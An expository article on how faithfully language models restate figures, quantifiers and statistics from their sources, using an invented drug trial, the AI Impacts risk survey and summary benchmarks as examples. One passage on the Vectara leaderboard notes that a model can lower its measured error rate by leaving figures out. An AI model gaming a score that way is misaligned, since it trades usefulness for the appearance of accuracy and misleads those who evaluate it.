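# How faithfully language models restate numbers, quantifiers and statistical claims from their sources

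## What does it mean to restate a quantitative claim faithfully?

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. When asked to summarize a document, it writes new text piece by piece, basing each piece on the document and on what it has already written. A summary shortens the document while keeping its main information, and a paraphrase rewords the content at roughly the same length. People use language models to condense news stories, clinical trials, company accounts and scientific papers, all of which are full of figures. The model mostly rewrites sentences instead of copying them, so a figure usually ends up in a sentence that the original author never wrote.

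The source is the text, table or results file that the model restates. A restatement is faithful if it contains only what the source supports, and factual if it is true. Suppose a newspaper misprints an unemployment rate of 4.7% as 4.1%. A summary that gives 4.1% is faithful but false. If the correct figure was in the model's training data, the model could give 4.7% instead, which would be true but unfaithful.

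In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe a model's summary of a BBC article about a party picking its candidate for mayor of London. The summary got the candidate's name wrong and placed the election in 2016, which was the correct year but appeared nowhere in the article. The systems they tested were all far weaker than today's, and over 90% of the additions with no basis in the source article were wrong. Maynez and colleagues still favour tolerating additions that are true and improve the summary. That seems hard to defend for numbers, because readers will assume that a figure in a summary comes from the source.

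Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference formally. Break an answer into single claims $c$, and let $R$ be the reference text. Write $R \models c$ when $R$ gives sufficient evidence for $c$. Then

$$\text{unfaithful: some } c \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$\text{incorrect: some } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and untrue}$$

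The two definitions differ in how they treat a true detail that is missing from the reference. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers to quiz-style questions from three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) and had people label them for correctness. Automatic labellers that applied the faithfulness definition tended to flag answers that people had accepted. Valjakka and colleagues agree that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries, which are meant to restate their source.

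### The parts of a quantitative claim

Take an invented result from a trial of a blood-pressure drug:

> After 12 weeks, systolic blood pressure had fallen by at least 10 mmHg in 38.3% of the 240 adults given drug A and 21.7% of the 240 given a placebo (difference 16.7 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 8.6 to 24.7).

Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading, usually given in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the difference. The statistic is a threshold share, the share of people in a group whose value is at or above a stated level. Other trials report a mean or a median, the middle value of the group. The table changes one part of the sentence at a time.

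| Part | In the trial sentence | Restatement with that part changed |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 38.3 | "33.8% of the adults given drug A had a fall of at least 10 mmHg." |
| Unit | percentage points, for the difference | "Drug A raised the share by 16.7%." (A rise from 21.7% to 38.3% is a rise of about 77%.) |
| Quantity measured | a fall of at least 10 mmHg | "38.3% of the adults given drug A reached a normal blood pressure." |
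| Statistic | a share of people | "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 38.3% on average." |
| Denominator | the 240 adults given drug A | "38.3% of the adults in the trial had a fall of at least 10 mmHg." (Over both groups it is 30.0%.) |
| Comparison group | placebo | "…against 21.7% of those given an older drug." |
| Time | 12 weeks | "After 12 months, 38.3% of the adults given drug A…" |
| Precision | one decimal place | "38.30% of the adults given drug A…" (92 of 240 is 38.33%.) |
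| Stated uncertainty | a 95% confidence interval | "The benefit is certain to lie between 8.6 and 24.7 percentage points." |

Every restatement in the last column is false or unsupported, but only the one in the first row contains a number missing from the source. An automatic check that looks for each number somewhere in the source would pass the other eight.

*Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (Babaiha, Geissler and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list of parts for medical findings. It defines a unit of evidence as a single estimate of one property, in one population or trial arm, under one comparison and at one time. Its worked example is the 2020 trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine, which reported 95% efficacy. The trial compared the vaccine with a placebo in people aged 16 or over, and the 95% figure covers confirmed symptomatic cases from seven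 days after the second dose in those with no earlier infection. There were 8 such cases with the vaccine and 162 with the placebo, in groups of about equal size, so the 95% is the reduction in cases: $1 - 8/162 \approx 0.95$. Restating this as "the vaccine protected 95% of people" wrongly turns the reduction in cases into a share of people. Nearly everyone in the placebo group also stayed free of symptomatic Covid over the same months.

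Many quantitative claims contain no digits. A quantifier is a word for how many or how much, such as "most" in "*most* adults given drug A did not reach a 10 mmHg fall". That claim is correct, since 61.7% did not. A generic is a general statement with no quantifier, such as "drug A lowers blood pressure". A hedge lowers the stated certainty, as in "drug A *may* lower blood pressure". Definitions of a hedge vary. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) includes "many", "approximately" and the "up to" in "a grant of up to NIS 4,000" (shekels), although "up to" limits the size of the grant and does not lower the stated certainty.

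### Entailment as the test

A restatement is faithful if the source entails it, meaning it must be true if the source is. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a version that anyone can apply by putting "According to the source" in front of the sentence and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree.

Applying the test can take some arithmetic. *EQUATE* (2019), by Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, is a set of entailment problems about quantities. In one problem, a candidate named Dewhurst has 48% of the vote in a primary election with 99.6% of precincts counted. It follows that he failed to reach 50%, because even if he won every vote in the remaining 0.4% of precincts, he would end at a little over 48% (assuming precincts of similar size). In another problem, both sentences contain the same number, but "Obama cuts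 tax rate to 28%" does not follow from "Obama wants to cut tax rate to 28%" because the verbs differ.

A faithful summary can be vaguer than its source but not more exact, because "38.3%" entails "more than a third" but not the reverse. Not all grading guidelines enforce this. Those in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) accept a change in the level of detail either way, including more specific terms in place of broader ones, as long as the original information is preserved. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a much stricter rule, under which the source must support each claim directly or entail it trivially, and any doubt counts against the sentence. The same summary could score well under one rule and badly under the other, so a faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

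Faithfulness is harder to judge when a restatement relies on outside knowledge. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give the example of an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collects his sixth "green jacket", which a model restated as six wins at the Masters Tournament. The restatement is true, but only someone who knows golf could infer it from the article. Ding and colleagues put sentences in a separate class if they follow from the document only with the help of outside knowledge. They don't count knowing what words mean as outside knowledge. On average across the models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, about 9% of the sentences in their collection fell into this class.

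### Rounding, conversion and arithmetic

No one would object to a summary that rounded 38.3% to 38%, since by the usual convention a written 38 covers 37.5 to 38.5. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) uses the same convention in ARATest, software that checks the claims in research papers against the papers' own tables, so a stated 8.4 can stand for 8.35 to 8.45. The text of one published paper said a training method was 8.4 times as fast as a rival, but the training times in the table, 5,128.3 and 592.1, give a ratio of 8.66. Rounding can't explain the difference, and the paper's authors confirmed the mistake.

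People are looser than this in conversation. Cummins (2019), in *Some contexts requiring precise number meanings*, notes that hearers can judge "100 people attended" true when 98 or 102 came. Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, traces the effect to speakers' preference for short expressions and for prominent points on a scale, which is why people read "one hundred" loosely but not "ninety-seven". How much looseness is acceptable also depends on the setting. In *TabVer* (2024), Aly and Vlachos observe that "Messi scored a hundred goals" might be acceptable on social media when the record shows 101, but would not be in a scientific article. Writing 101 when the record shows 100 is harder to excuse in any setting, because nobody rounds to 101. So a headline can fairly report 38.3% as "about 40%", but a table of trial results that lists it as just "40%" is wrong.

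Some software instead applies a fixed margin. *CHI*, a score for errors in summaries (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026), treats two numbers as matching when they are within 5% of each other, so "approximately 2.5 million" can stand for 2,487,000. The same margin lets 51% stand for 49%, which turns a minority into a majority. Rounding is unacceptable when it moves the number across a threshold that matters to the claim, or when the context calls for more digits than the summary keeps.

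Converting units requires a factor that the source may not contain. A fall of 10 mmHg is a fall of 1.33 kilopascals, and it seems reasonable to treat the fixed factor as part of what the units mean, much like knowledge of the language in Ding and colleagues' scheme. Converting €2 million into dollars, however, requires an exchange rate for a particular day, and unless the source gives one, the dollar figure depends on outside information.

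Converting units can also add precision that the source didn't have. Zhang, Aurelia and Tang (2026), in *UncertaintyVis*, discuss a research centre of "nearly 70,000 square meters", which text-to-chart systems draw as a bar of exactly 70,000. "About 750,000 square feet" would be a fair conversion. A calculator gives 753,474 square feet, which is more exact than "nearly" allows. Time units cause a milder problem. Twelve weeks is 84 days and three months is about 91, so restating "12 weeks" as "about three months" is acceptable in a news story but not in a dosing schedule.

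A sum or difference is faithful when the source contains everything needed to calculate it. Rashkin and colleagues consider the statement that the whole "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes, based on three film runtimes of 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The addition is right, but the reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the figures refer to the theatrical editions. In another of their examples, George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released an album in November 1968, so he was 25 at the time. If the source had given only the years, 24 would also have been possible.

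Two percentages can be added only if the groups they count do not overlap. If 30% of patients had headaches and 20% had nausea, the share with either could be anything from 30% to 50%. Averaging two different rates gives the overall rate only if the groups are the same size. In the invented trial, the midpoint of 38.3% and 21.7%, which is 30%, is the right overall figure because each group had 240 people. If the rates were the same but the group with the lower rate had only 120 people, the overall share would be about 33%.

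Subtracting rounded figures can give a different result from subtracting the exact ones, as the trial sentence shows. Its two shares, 38.3% and 21.7%, differ by 16.6 percentage points, but it gives the difference as 16.7. Both are correct arithmetic, because the shares are rounded from counts of 92 and 52 people out of 240, and the difference of 40 people is 16.67%. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI-built financial spreadsheets, requires full precision in the intermediate steps and rounding only in the final figure. A model given only the rounded shares cannot follow this rule, because the true difference could be anywhere between 16.5 and 16.7, but it can still write "about 17 percentage points". Babaiha and colleagues would label each figure as copied, converted or calculated, which would at least show readers where to look when two figures disagree.

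### Omission and distortion

A summary omits most of its source but can still be entailed by it. If the trial sentence loses its confidence interval, for example, what remains still follows from the source. Under the 2025 multi-domain guidelines, a sentence counts as consistent even if it omits every specific detail. An omission distorts the source only if the remaining words assert something the source does not support.

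Cutting words can leave the remaining claim unchanged or make it stronger. The interval was a separate claim, so removing it didn't change the rest. But the words "given drug A" restrict the claim to some of the adults. Without them, the sentence becomes "38.3% of the adults had a fall of at least 10 mmHg", which covers all 480 people and is false. "Nearly", "at least" and "in this trial" also restrict claims, so a model that drops them to save space makes the claim stronger.

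A restatement can be accurate and still mislead because of what it omits. The source entails the sentence "After 12 weeks, 38.3% of the adults given drug A had a fall in systolic blood pressure of at least 10 mmHg", but a reader who isn't told that 21.7% of the adults on a placebo had the same fall will probably credit the drug with the whole 38.3%. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, warn of a related omission, giving a relative figure without its baseline. "The drug doubled the risk of stroke" is true whether the risk rose from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 or from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10. They also report that people choose a treatment more readily when they hear of a 95% survival rate than of a 5% fatality rate. Each of those figures entails the other, so entailment gives no reason to prefer either, and Schneider and colleagues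 advise giving both.

Misleading omission therefore needs to be checked separately from faithfulness, by asking whether someone who read only the summary would come to believe something that the source rules out. For the trial, adding "against 21.7% with a placebo" would fix the omission.

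## What goes wrong when a median is restated as a share of people?

Surveys of forecasts are easy to misreport because they use percentages both for the chance each person gives and for the share of people who gave it. Suppose ten people each estimate the chance of some event, and their answers in order are 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%. The median is 5%, the average of the fifth and sixth answers. A summary that restates this as "5% of respondents expect the event" has turned a chance into a share of people. The answers don't support that claim, and 5% of ten isn't a whole number of people. But a check that only looks for matching numbers would pass the summary, because the number 5 is in the source.

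The number of people who expect the event depends on what counts as expecting it. Nine of the ten think it possible, four give it at least a 10% chance, and only one gives it a chance as high as 50%. You can't work out any of these shares from the median, and another group of ten with the same median can have quite different shares.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (%) | 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 |
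| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Share who gave at least 5% | 60% | 70% |
| Share who gave at least 10% | 40% | 0% |

### What a median allows

A median $m$ guarantees that at least half of the group gave $m$ or more, and that at least half gave $m$ or less. Now take some threshold $t$ above the median. Anyone who gave at least $t$ gave more than $m$, and no more than half of the group can have done that. So

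$$t \le m:\ \text{share giving at least } t \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad t > m:\ \text{share giving at least } t \ \le\ \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A summary based only on a median of 5% can say that at least half of the respondents gave a chance of 5% or more, and that no more than half gave 10% or more. The true share at 10% or more could be zero, as in the second group, or as high as half, since the median is also 5% if five people answer 0% and five answer 10%. Even "most gave 5% or more" goes slightly too far, because the share could be exactly half.

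The rule also works in the other direction. If 51% of a group gave an answer of at least 10%, the median answer must be at least 10%. This lets a reader check a report's figures against each other without seeing the individual answers.

### The AI Impacts survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the questions. One asked respondents to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents also received one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The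 table shows the threshold shares next to the medians and means, which also appear in the 2024 preprint of the same title.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
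| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Three of the four questions have the same median but shares of 38%, 41% and 47%, so knowing the median isn't enough to work out the share. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share who gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%.

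A median can also exaggerate a difference. The median doubles from 5% to 10% between the general question about extinction and the one about losing control, while the share of researchers who answered at least 10% rises only from 47% to 51%. Because those shares fall on either side of half and people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion was presumably enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The sentence "Researchers thought the risk twice as high when the question mentioned control" would match the medians but overstate how much the answers differed.

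The paper is inconsistent about the threshold. In the text, Grace and colleagues say that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a chance "greater than 10%", but their chart of the same shares is labeled "10% or higher". Only the chart's label fits the median for the question about control, which was 10%. If 51% had given more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%. A summary that copied the sentence from the text would almost certainly be false, even though it restated that sentence faithfully.

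The same check reveals a bigger problem in an appendix. In one table, 71% of the respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of such machines gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In another, the median for that outcome is 5% among those who had thought more about the subject. If both tables cover the same people, at least one of them must be wrong, because a median of 5% means that at most half of the group gave more than 10%.

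### How people misreported the survey

People wrote all the reports in this part, so the reports don't show how often language models make mistakes. They do show which mistakes are easy to make when restating the survey's results.

After the 2022 survey, Grace (2023) warned about the most basic mistake in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* She explained that a median of 5% means the researcher in the middle of the range of opinion gives extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance, not that about 5% of researchers expect such outcomes, which would be much less alarming. Nearly half of the respondents gave a chance of 10% or more, and 9% gave at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016.

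A similar swap seems to have happened with the survey's date forecasts, where a 10% chance was restated as 10% of the experts. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI Impacts asked when AI would exceed human performance, and "the median expert answered 2061, and 10% answered 2026". The closest match in the survey results is the 2016 forecast, which gave a 50% chance by 2061 and a 10% chance by 2025.

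Good practice in communicating statistics may make this mistake easier. Schneider and colleagues advise communicators to follow a phrase such as "a 5% success rate" with "it will work for five out of every 100 people". That is sound advice for a treatment, where the percentage counts patients. But when the percentage is the chance of a single event, the only people mentioned are the experts who gave the forecast, and the percentage could be mistaken for a share of them.

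Many journalists correctly reported the 5% as a chance but misstated who had given that answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of early January 2024 as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That claim makes the median sound like a shared belief, although only two people in the first group of ten above gave 5%. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* says a majority "thought there was a 5% chance". That majority was the 58% who gave *at least* 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Many of them gave far more, and one in ten of all respondents gave at least 25%.

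Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, called the 5% the "mean prediction" for two of the questions about extinction. It was the median for both, and the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. He also quoted the paper's "greater than 10 percent" sentence word for word, spreading its mistake to a wider audience.

The 2022 survey led to a different mistake, about the denominator. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. According to BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made nearly the same claim in a talk, but named "our inability to control AI" as the cause. This matches the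 survey's question about control, which 162 people answered. Their median was 10%, so at least half of those 162 gave 10% or more, but not necessarily half of all AI researchers. (Tegmark may instead have rounded up the 48% who gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome.) Both men also left out "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which the question about control counted together with extinction. BroBible's headline also dropped the 10%, which weakened the claim, since anyone who gives more than 0% believes that AI *could* cause extinction.

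A summary that says "AI researchers" when the source has 162 respondents generalizes first to everyone who took the survey and then to the whole field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that few people answered each question because the survey assigned questions at random, not because people skipped them. The 162 are therefore a fair sample of the 738 participants, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. It is less clear that the 738 represent AI researchers in general, because they were only 17% of those invited. AI Impacts argues that worried researchers did not drive the result, since in 2023 the respondents who had thought little about the issue also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence about the median but much weaker evidence that half of all researchers would give at least 10%, because that share can change a lot while the median stays the same. The source supports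 "about half of the respondents to one question", and a summary that claims more should at least mark it as an inference.

A correct version can be short. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares an audience at Harvard with the AI researchers, quotes the general question about extinction in full and gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers.

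### Related swaps

Several other pairs of statistics are as easy to confuse as a median and a share. In most of these cases, the number is right but the statistic is misnamed.

The mean is well above the median when a few answers are much higher than the rest, as with Felton's 5% and the true mean of 16.2%. In the first group of ten, the person who answered 50% contributes 5 points of the 10.4% mean. If that person had answered 100%, the mean would have been 15.4% and the median would still have been 5%.

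*Standard deviation and standard error.* The standard deviation measures how widely the individual answers spread. The standard error measures how far the mean of a sample is likely to be from the mean of the population, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. For the general question about extinction, the standard deviation was 23 percentage points, so the standard error is

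$$\frac{23}{\sqrt{1321}} \approx 0.6$$

The preprint reports standard deviations in its table and standard errors in its charts. Anyone who mistook 0.6 for the standard deviation would conclude that nearly all the researchers answered about 16%, when they disagreed widely. AI research agents have also reported a standard deviation as a mean.

The share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, a drop of 10 percentage points, or about 21%. Writing "the share fell by 10%" would imply that the new figure was about 43%.

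*Relative and absolute risk.* A drug that lowers a risk from 10% to 7% lowers it by 3 percentage points, or by 30%. The relative figure means little without the starting risk. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) uses data on strokes over five years in people taking drugs for high blood pressure. Treatment cut the risk by 40% in every group. For people who started with a 20% risk, that was a fall of 8 percentage points, and doctors had to treat about 13 people to prevent one stroke. For people who started at 1.5%, it was a fall of 0.6 points, and doctors had to treat 167. A summary that reported "a 40% lower risk" would be equally accurate for both groups, though the absolute benefit was about 13 times as large for the first.

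Restating "no significant difference" as "no difference" is an error, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. Suppose the invented blood-pressure trial had a tenth as many people, and 9 of 24 responded to the drug against 5 of 24 to the placebo. The difference would still be 16.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −9 to 42. The difference would not be significant, because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes large benefits, so the trial would not show that the drug does nothing.

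The AI Impacts paper has a milder case. Half of the respondents to a question about AI safety research saw an extra example in the wording, and according to an appendix, the resulting difference in answers was not significant. The main text says that the example "did not affect results". This rewording does little harm because 1,329 people answered and the estimated difference was only about 3% of a standard deviation. It would be a serious error in the trial with 24 people per group.

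### What is known about language models

No published test seems to isolate these swaps in language models. Broader tests of summaries catch some errors of this kind, but their totals also include errors like wrong dates and misspelled names, so they give no rate for any particular swap. A more specific test would not be hard to build. A model could summarize pairs of invented surveys with the same median but different threshold shares, like the two groups of ten, and graders could count how often it stated a share that the source didn't support.

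One recent example suggests that a strong model can avoid confusing these statistics. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the published report, which covers answers from the 59 people who agreed to share them. The organisers checked every claim by hand and found no errors.

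The report had many places where a median could have been swapped for a share of respondents. It gives a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a standard deviation of 24.2, and nine respondents (15%) put the chance at 70% or above. It gives 2033 as the median year for a 50% chance of AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Separately, it reports that 22% of respondents thought such AI was at least 50% likely by 2030, and 73% thought so by 2035. These figures pass the check described earlier, because a median of 2033 requires that no more than half of respondents thought so for 2030 and at least half did for 2035.

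This is still only one report, and its publishers did the checking. Even if a check of 60 independent numerical claims found no errors, the true error rate could be nearly 5%.

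## How often do summaries by language models get the numbers wrong?

In the study that measured this most directly, between 35% and 71% of clinical-trial summaries had at least a small fault in their numbers. That range comes from one person's reading of 51 summaries. Most other studies count something broader, such as all unsupported claims, and the share that involves wrong numbers is unknown. The models in these studies date from 2024 to early 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about today's strongest models.

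### Scoring the numbers directly

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize the records of 200 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. The trials covered cancer (146), mental health (34) and type 2 diabetes (20). Each model wrote three summaries of 150 to 200 words for every trial: one for doctors, one for patients and one for insurers and others who pay for treatment. Williams prompted the models to use only the record and to say when data was missing.

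One annotator then scored 51 of the 1,800 summaries on six dimensions. A 3 meant the summary was fully faithful, a 2 meant it had a minor issue that would not seriously mislead anyone, and a 1 meant it had a clear violation, such as a made-up result. Two of the dimensions deal with numbers. *Factual accuracy* covers numerical results, including percentages, effect sizes and p-values (a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the treatment did nothing). *Statistical integrity* covers claims based on those results, such as whether a difference was significant and what its confidence interval was. In the invented blood-pressure trial, writing 33.8% for 38.3% would be an error of factual accuracy, while claiming a proven benefit when the confidence interval included zero would be an error of statistical integrity.

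Williams reports only the average scores, but on a three-point scale an average $\bar{s}$ limits how many summaries can have had a fault:

$$\frac{3-\bar{s}}{2} \ \le\ \text{share scoring below 3} \ \le\ 3-\bar{s} \quad (\text{and at most } 1)$$

The average for factual accuracy was 2.29, so the 51 summaries lost 36 points in total. Between 18 and 36 summaries were therefore faulty, depending on how many lost two points rather than one. The table shows the same calculation for the four averages that Williams gives in the text.

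| Dimension | Average score | Summaries with any fault | Summaries with a clear violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 1.55 | 73% to 100% | 45% to 73% |
| Factual accuracy | 2.29 | 35% to 71% | 0% to 35% |
| Selective reporting | 2.71 | 16% to 29% | 0% to 14% |
| Statistical integrity | 2.73 | 14% to 27% | 0% to 14% |

At least a third of these summaries had a numerical error, though possibly only careless rounding. The unsupported claims were more serious, with a clear violation in at least 45% of the summaries, but many of those claims may not have contained a number. Williams gives the example of a sentence about how a drug works, which could be true without appearing in the trial record.

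Statistical integrity scored much higher than factual accuracy (2.73 against 2.29). Williams's explanation is that models generally conveyed statistical claims correctly when the source contained them. The models probably also had fewer chances to misstate such claims. A 150-word summary might give six percentages and one statement about significance, and a summary with no such statement can't misstate it. The gap is therefore weak evidence that models handle confidence intervals better than percentages. Testing that would require counting the errors among summaries that mention an interval. A second annotator would also help, since one person's scores don't show how far another careful reader would agree.

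In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller test of stronger models. Before releasing the paper, they gave its full text to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5, and asked each for an abstract. They told the models to preserve quantitative details and not to reword quantities in ways that changed their precision or meaning. They marked eight errors in the five abstracts, with at least one in each.

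Two of the eight were wrong numbers. Claude wrote that the paper used eight measures of writing style, when it used seven. Qwen wrote that the gap between human and model summaries was widest on one fact-checking method, SAFE, at "0.08 to 0.13". The paper gives a range of 0.04 to 0.13 across four methods and no separate range for SAFE. Both of Qwen's figures appear in the paper, 0.13 as the top of that range and 0.08 as the bottom of an unrelated range about vocabulary, so value matching would have missed the error. Claude also wrote that agreement among the human raters was measured with Cohen's kappa, when the paper used Krippendorff's alpha.

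Two abstracts out of five is 40%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%, and all five restate the same document. One of the eight errors is doubtful. Liu and colleagues mark Gemini wrong for writing that models' bias towards their own summaries inflates their scores for informativeness and faithfulness. But the paper's appendix reports that the human lead on both qualities shrinks for all five models when each model's verdict on its own summary is included, so Gemini's sentence looks like a fair reading. If people can mark a supported sentence wrong in a summary of their own paper, annotators checking summaries of other people's trials presumably do too.

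### Counting every claim

The main test by Liu and colleagues is far larger, but it doesn't separate numbers from other content. The same five models summarized 11,499 documents: Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, transcripts of scientific talks, and EU laws in 24 languages. Four automatic methods, all running on GPT-5.4, split each summary into individual claims and looked for evidence for each one. One version of the test measured faithfulness by letting the methods consult only the source document. The table gives the average score from the four methods, roughly the percentage of claims that the source supports.

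| Documents | Human-written summaries | Average of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 84.3 | 78.0 |
| Scientific papers, rewritten for the public | 68.9 | 74.1 |
| Groups of news articles | 81.6 | 75.1 |
| Scientific talks | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| EU laws | 85.0 | 78.7 |

The checker found no basis in the source for more than a fifth of what the models wrote, but that figure is probably too high, because the human summaries scored nearly as low. The human summaries of EU laws are the official ones, and it is hard to believe that 15% of their claims are unsupported. More likely, the checker often misses evidence in a long document or rejects reasonable inferences.

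The differences between the table's rows and columns are more informative than the absolute scores. With the same checker, models scored about 6 points below people on four of the five kinds of document. The exception was science writing, where the human writers often added background that wasn't in the paper. Most of that background was evidently true, since the human scores recovered when Liu and colleagues let the checker also search the web. Human raters who didn't know which summaries came from models also found the human ones more faithful.

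Wrong numbers could make up a large or small share of these totals. Liu and colleagues list shifted quantities among the subtle distortions that are still hard to detect automatically. The checkers will therefore have marked some wrong figures as supported, and they also marked some correct sentences as errors.

### Scoring whole summaries and answers

Other tests score the summary as a whole. The best known is the hallucination leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that also sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. "Hallucination" usually means content that a model makes up, but on this leaderboard it means content that the source doesn't support. Each model summarizes about 7,700 articles on subjects from sport to law and medicine, using only the information in the article and no more than a fifth of its length. Vectara's detector then gives each summary a single score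 between 0 and 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

When Vectara relaunched the leaderboard with these articles in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released and much better at reasoning, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were much higher than on the old set of 1,000 articles and rose with the length and difficulty of the text, so a leaderboard score depends heavily on which articles are in the test. In a study by Liu and colleagues, LLM judges rated human summaries of scientific papers as more faithful than the models' summaries, and the gap grew from 0.26 points out of 5 for the shortest third of papers to 0.57 for the longest third.

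A single score per summary can hide number errors. Suppose a model summarizes a company's results in 200 words with twelve figures, one of which is wrong. Because nearly all of the text is supported, the score could easily stay above 0.5 and the summary would count as clean. If the detector catches the error, the summary counts as one hallucination, just as it would if all twelve figures were wrong or if the only fault were an invented quotation. So a hallucination rate of 13.6% sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of figures that are wrong.

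A model can also lower its error rate by leaving figures out. For example, "More patients improved on the drug than on the placebo" can't contain a wrong percentage. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries and the share of articles it summarized, and both help to show whether a model is avoiding errors by saying less. A count of the figures in each summary would help more. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the limitations of existing detection methods led Vectara's researchers to build FaithJudge, an LLM judge that is given examples of errors marked by people before it grades a summary.

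Studies of news have the same difficulty. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists assessed over 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found a significant issue in 45% of the answers, including problems with sourcing, and a major accuracy issue in 20%. Neither figure counts errors in numbers separately.

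An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, tested the same four assistants and found that 19% of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors, meaning incorrect statements, numbers or dates. So at most 19% of those answers had a wrong number that the journalists noticed and put in this category, and the true share could be far lower. The assistants also chose their own sources from the web. If one of them faithfully repeated an outdated article, the journalists could still mark the answer inaccurate, so these rates partly measure factuality.

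### When the numbers are right but the conclusion changes

A summary can get every figure right and still mislead, as in the blood-pressure example, where the placebo result was missing. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summaries of company reports change the conclusion a reader draws. The study used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. All came from companies in the S&P 100, a list of large American firms, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025.

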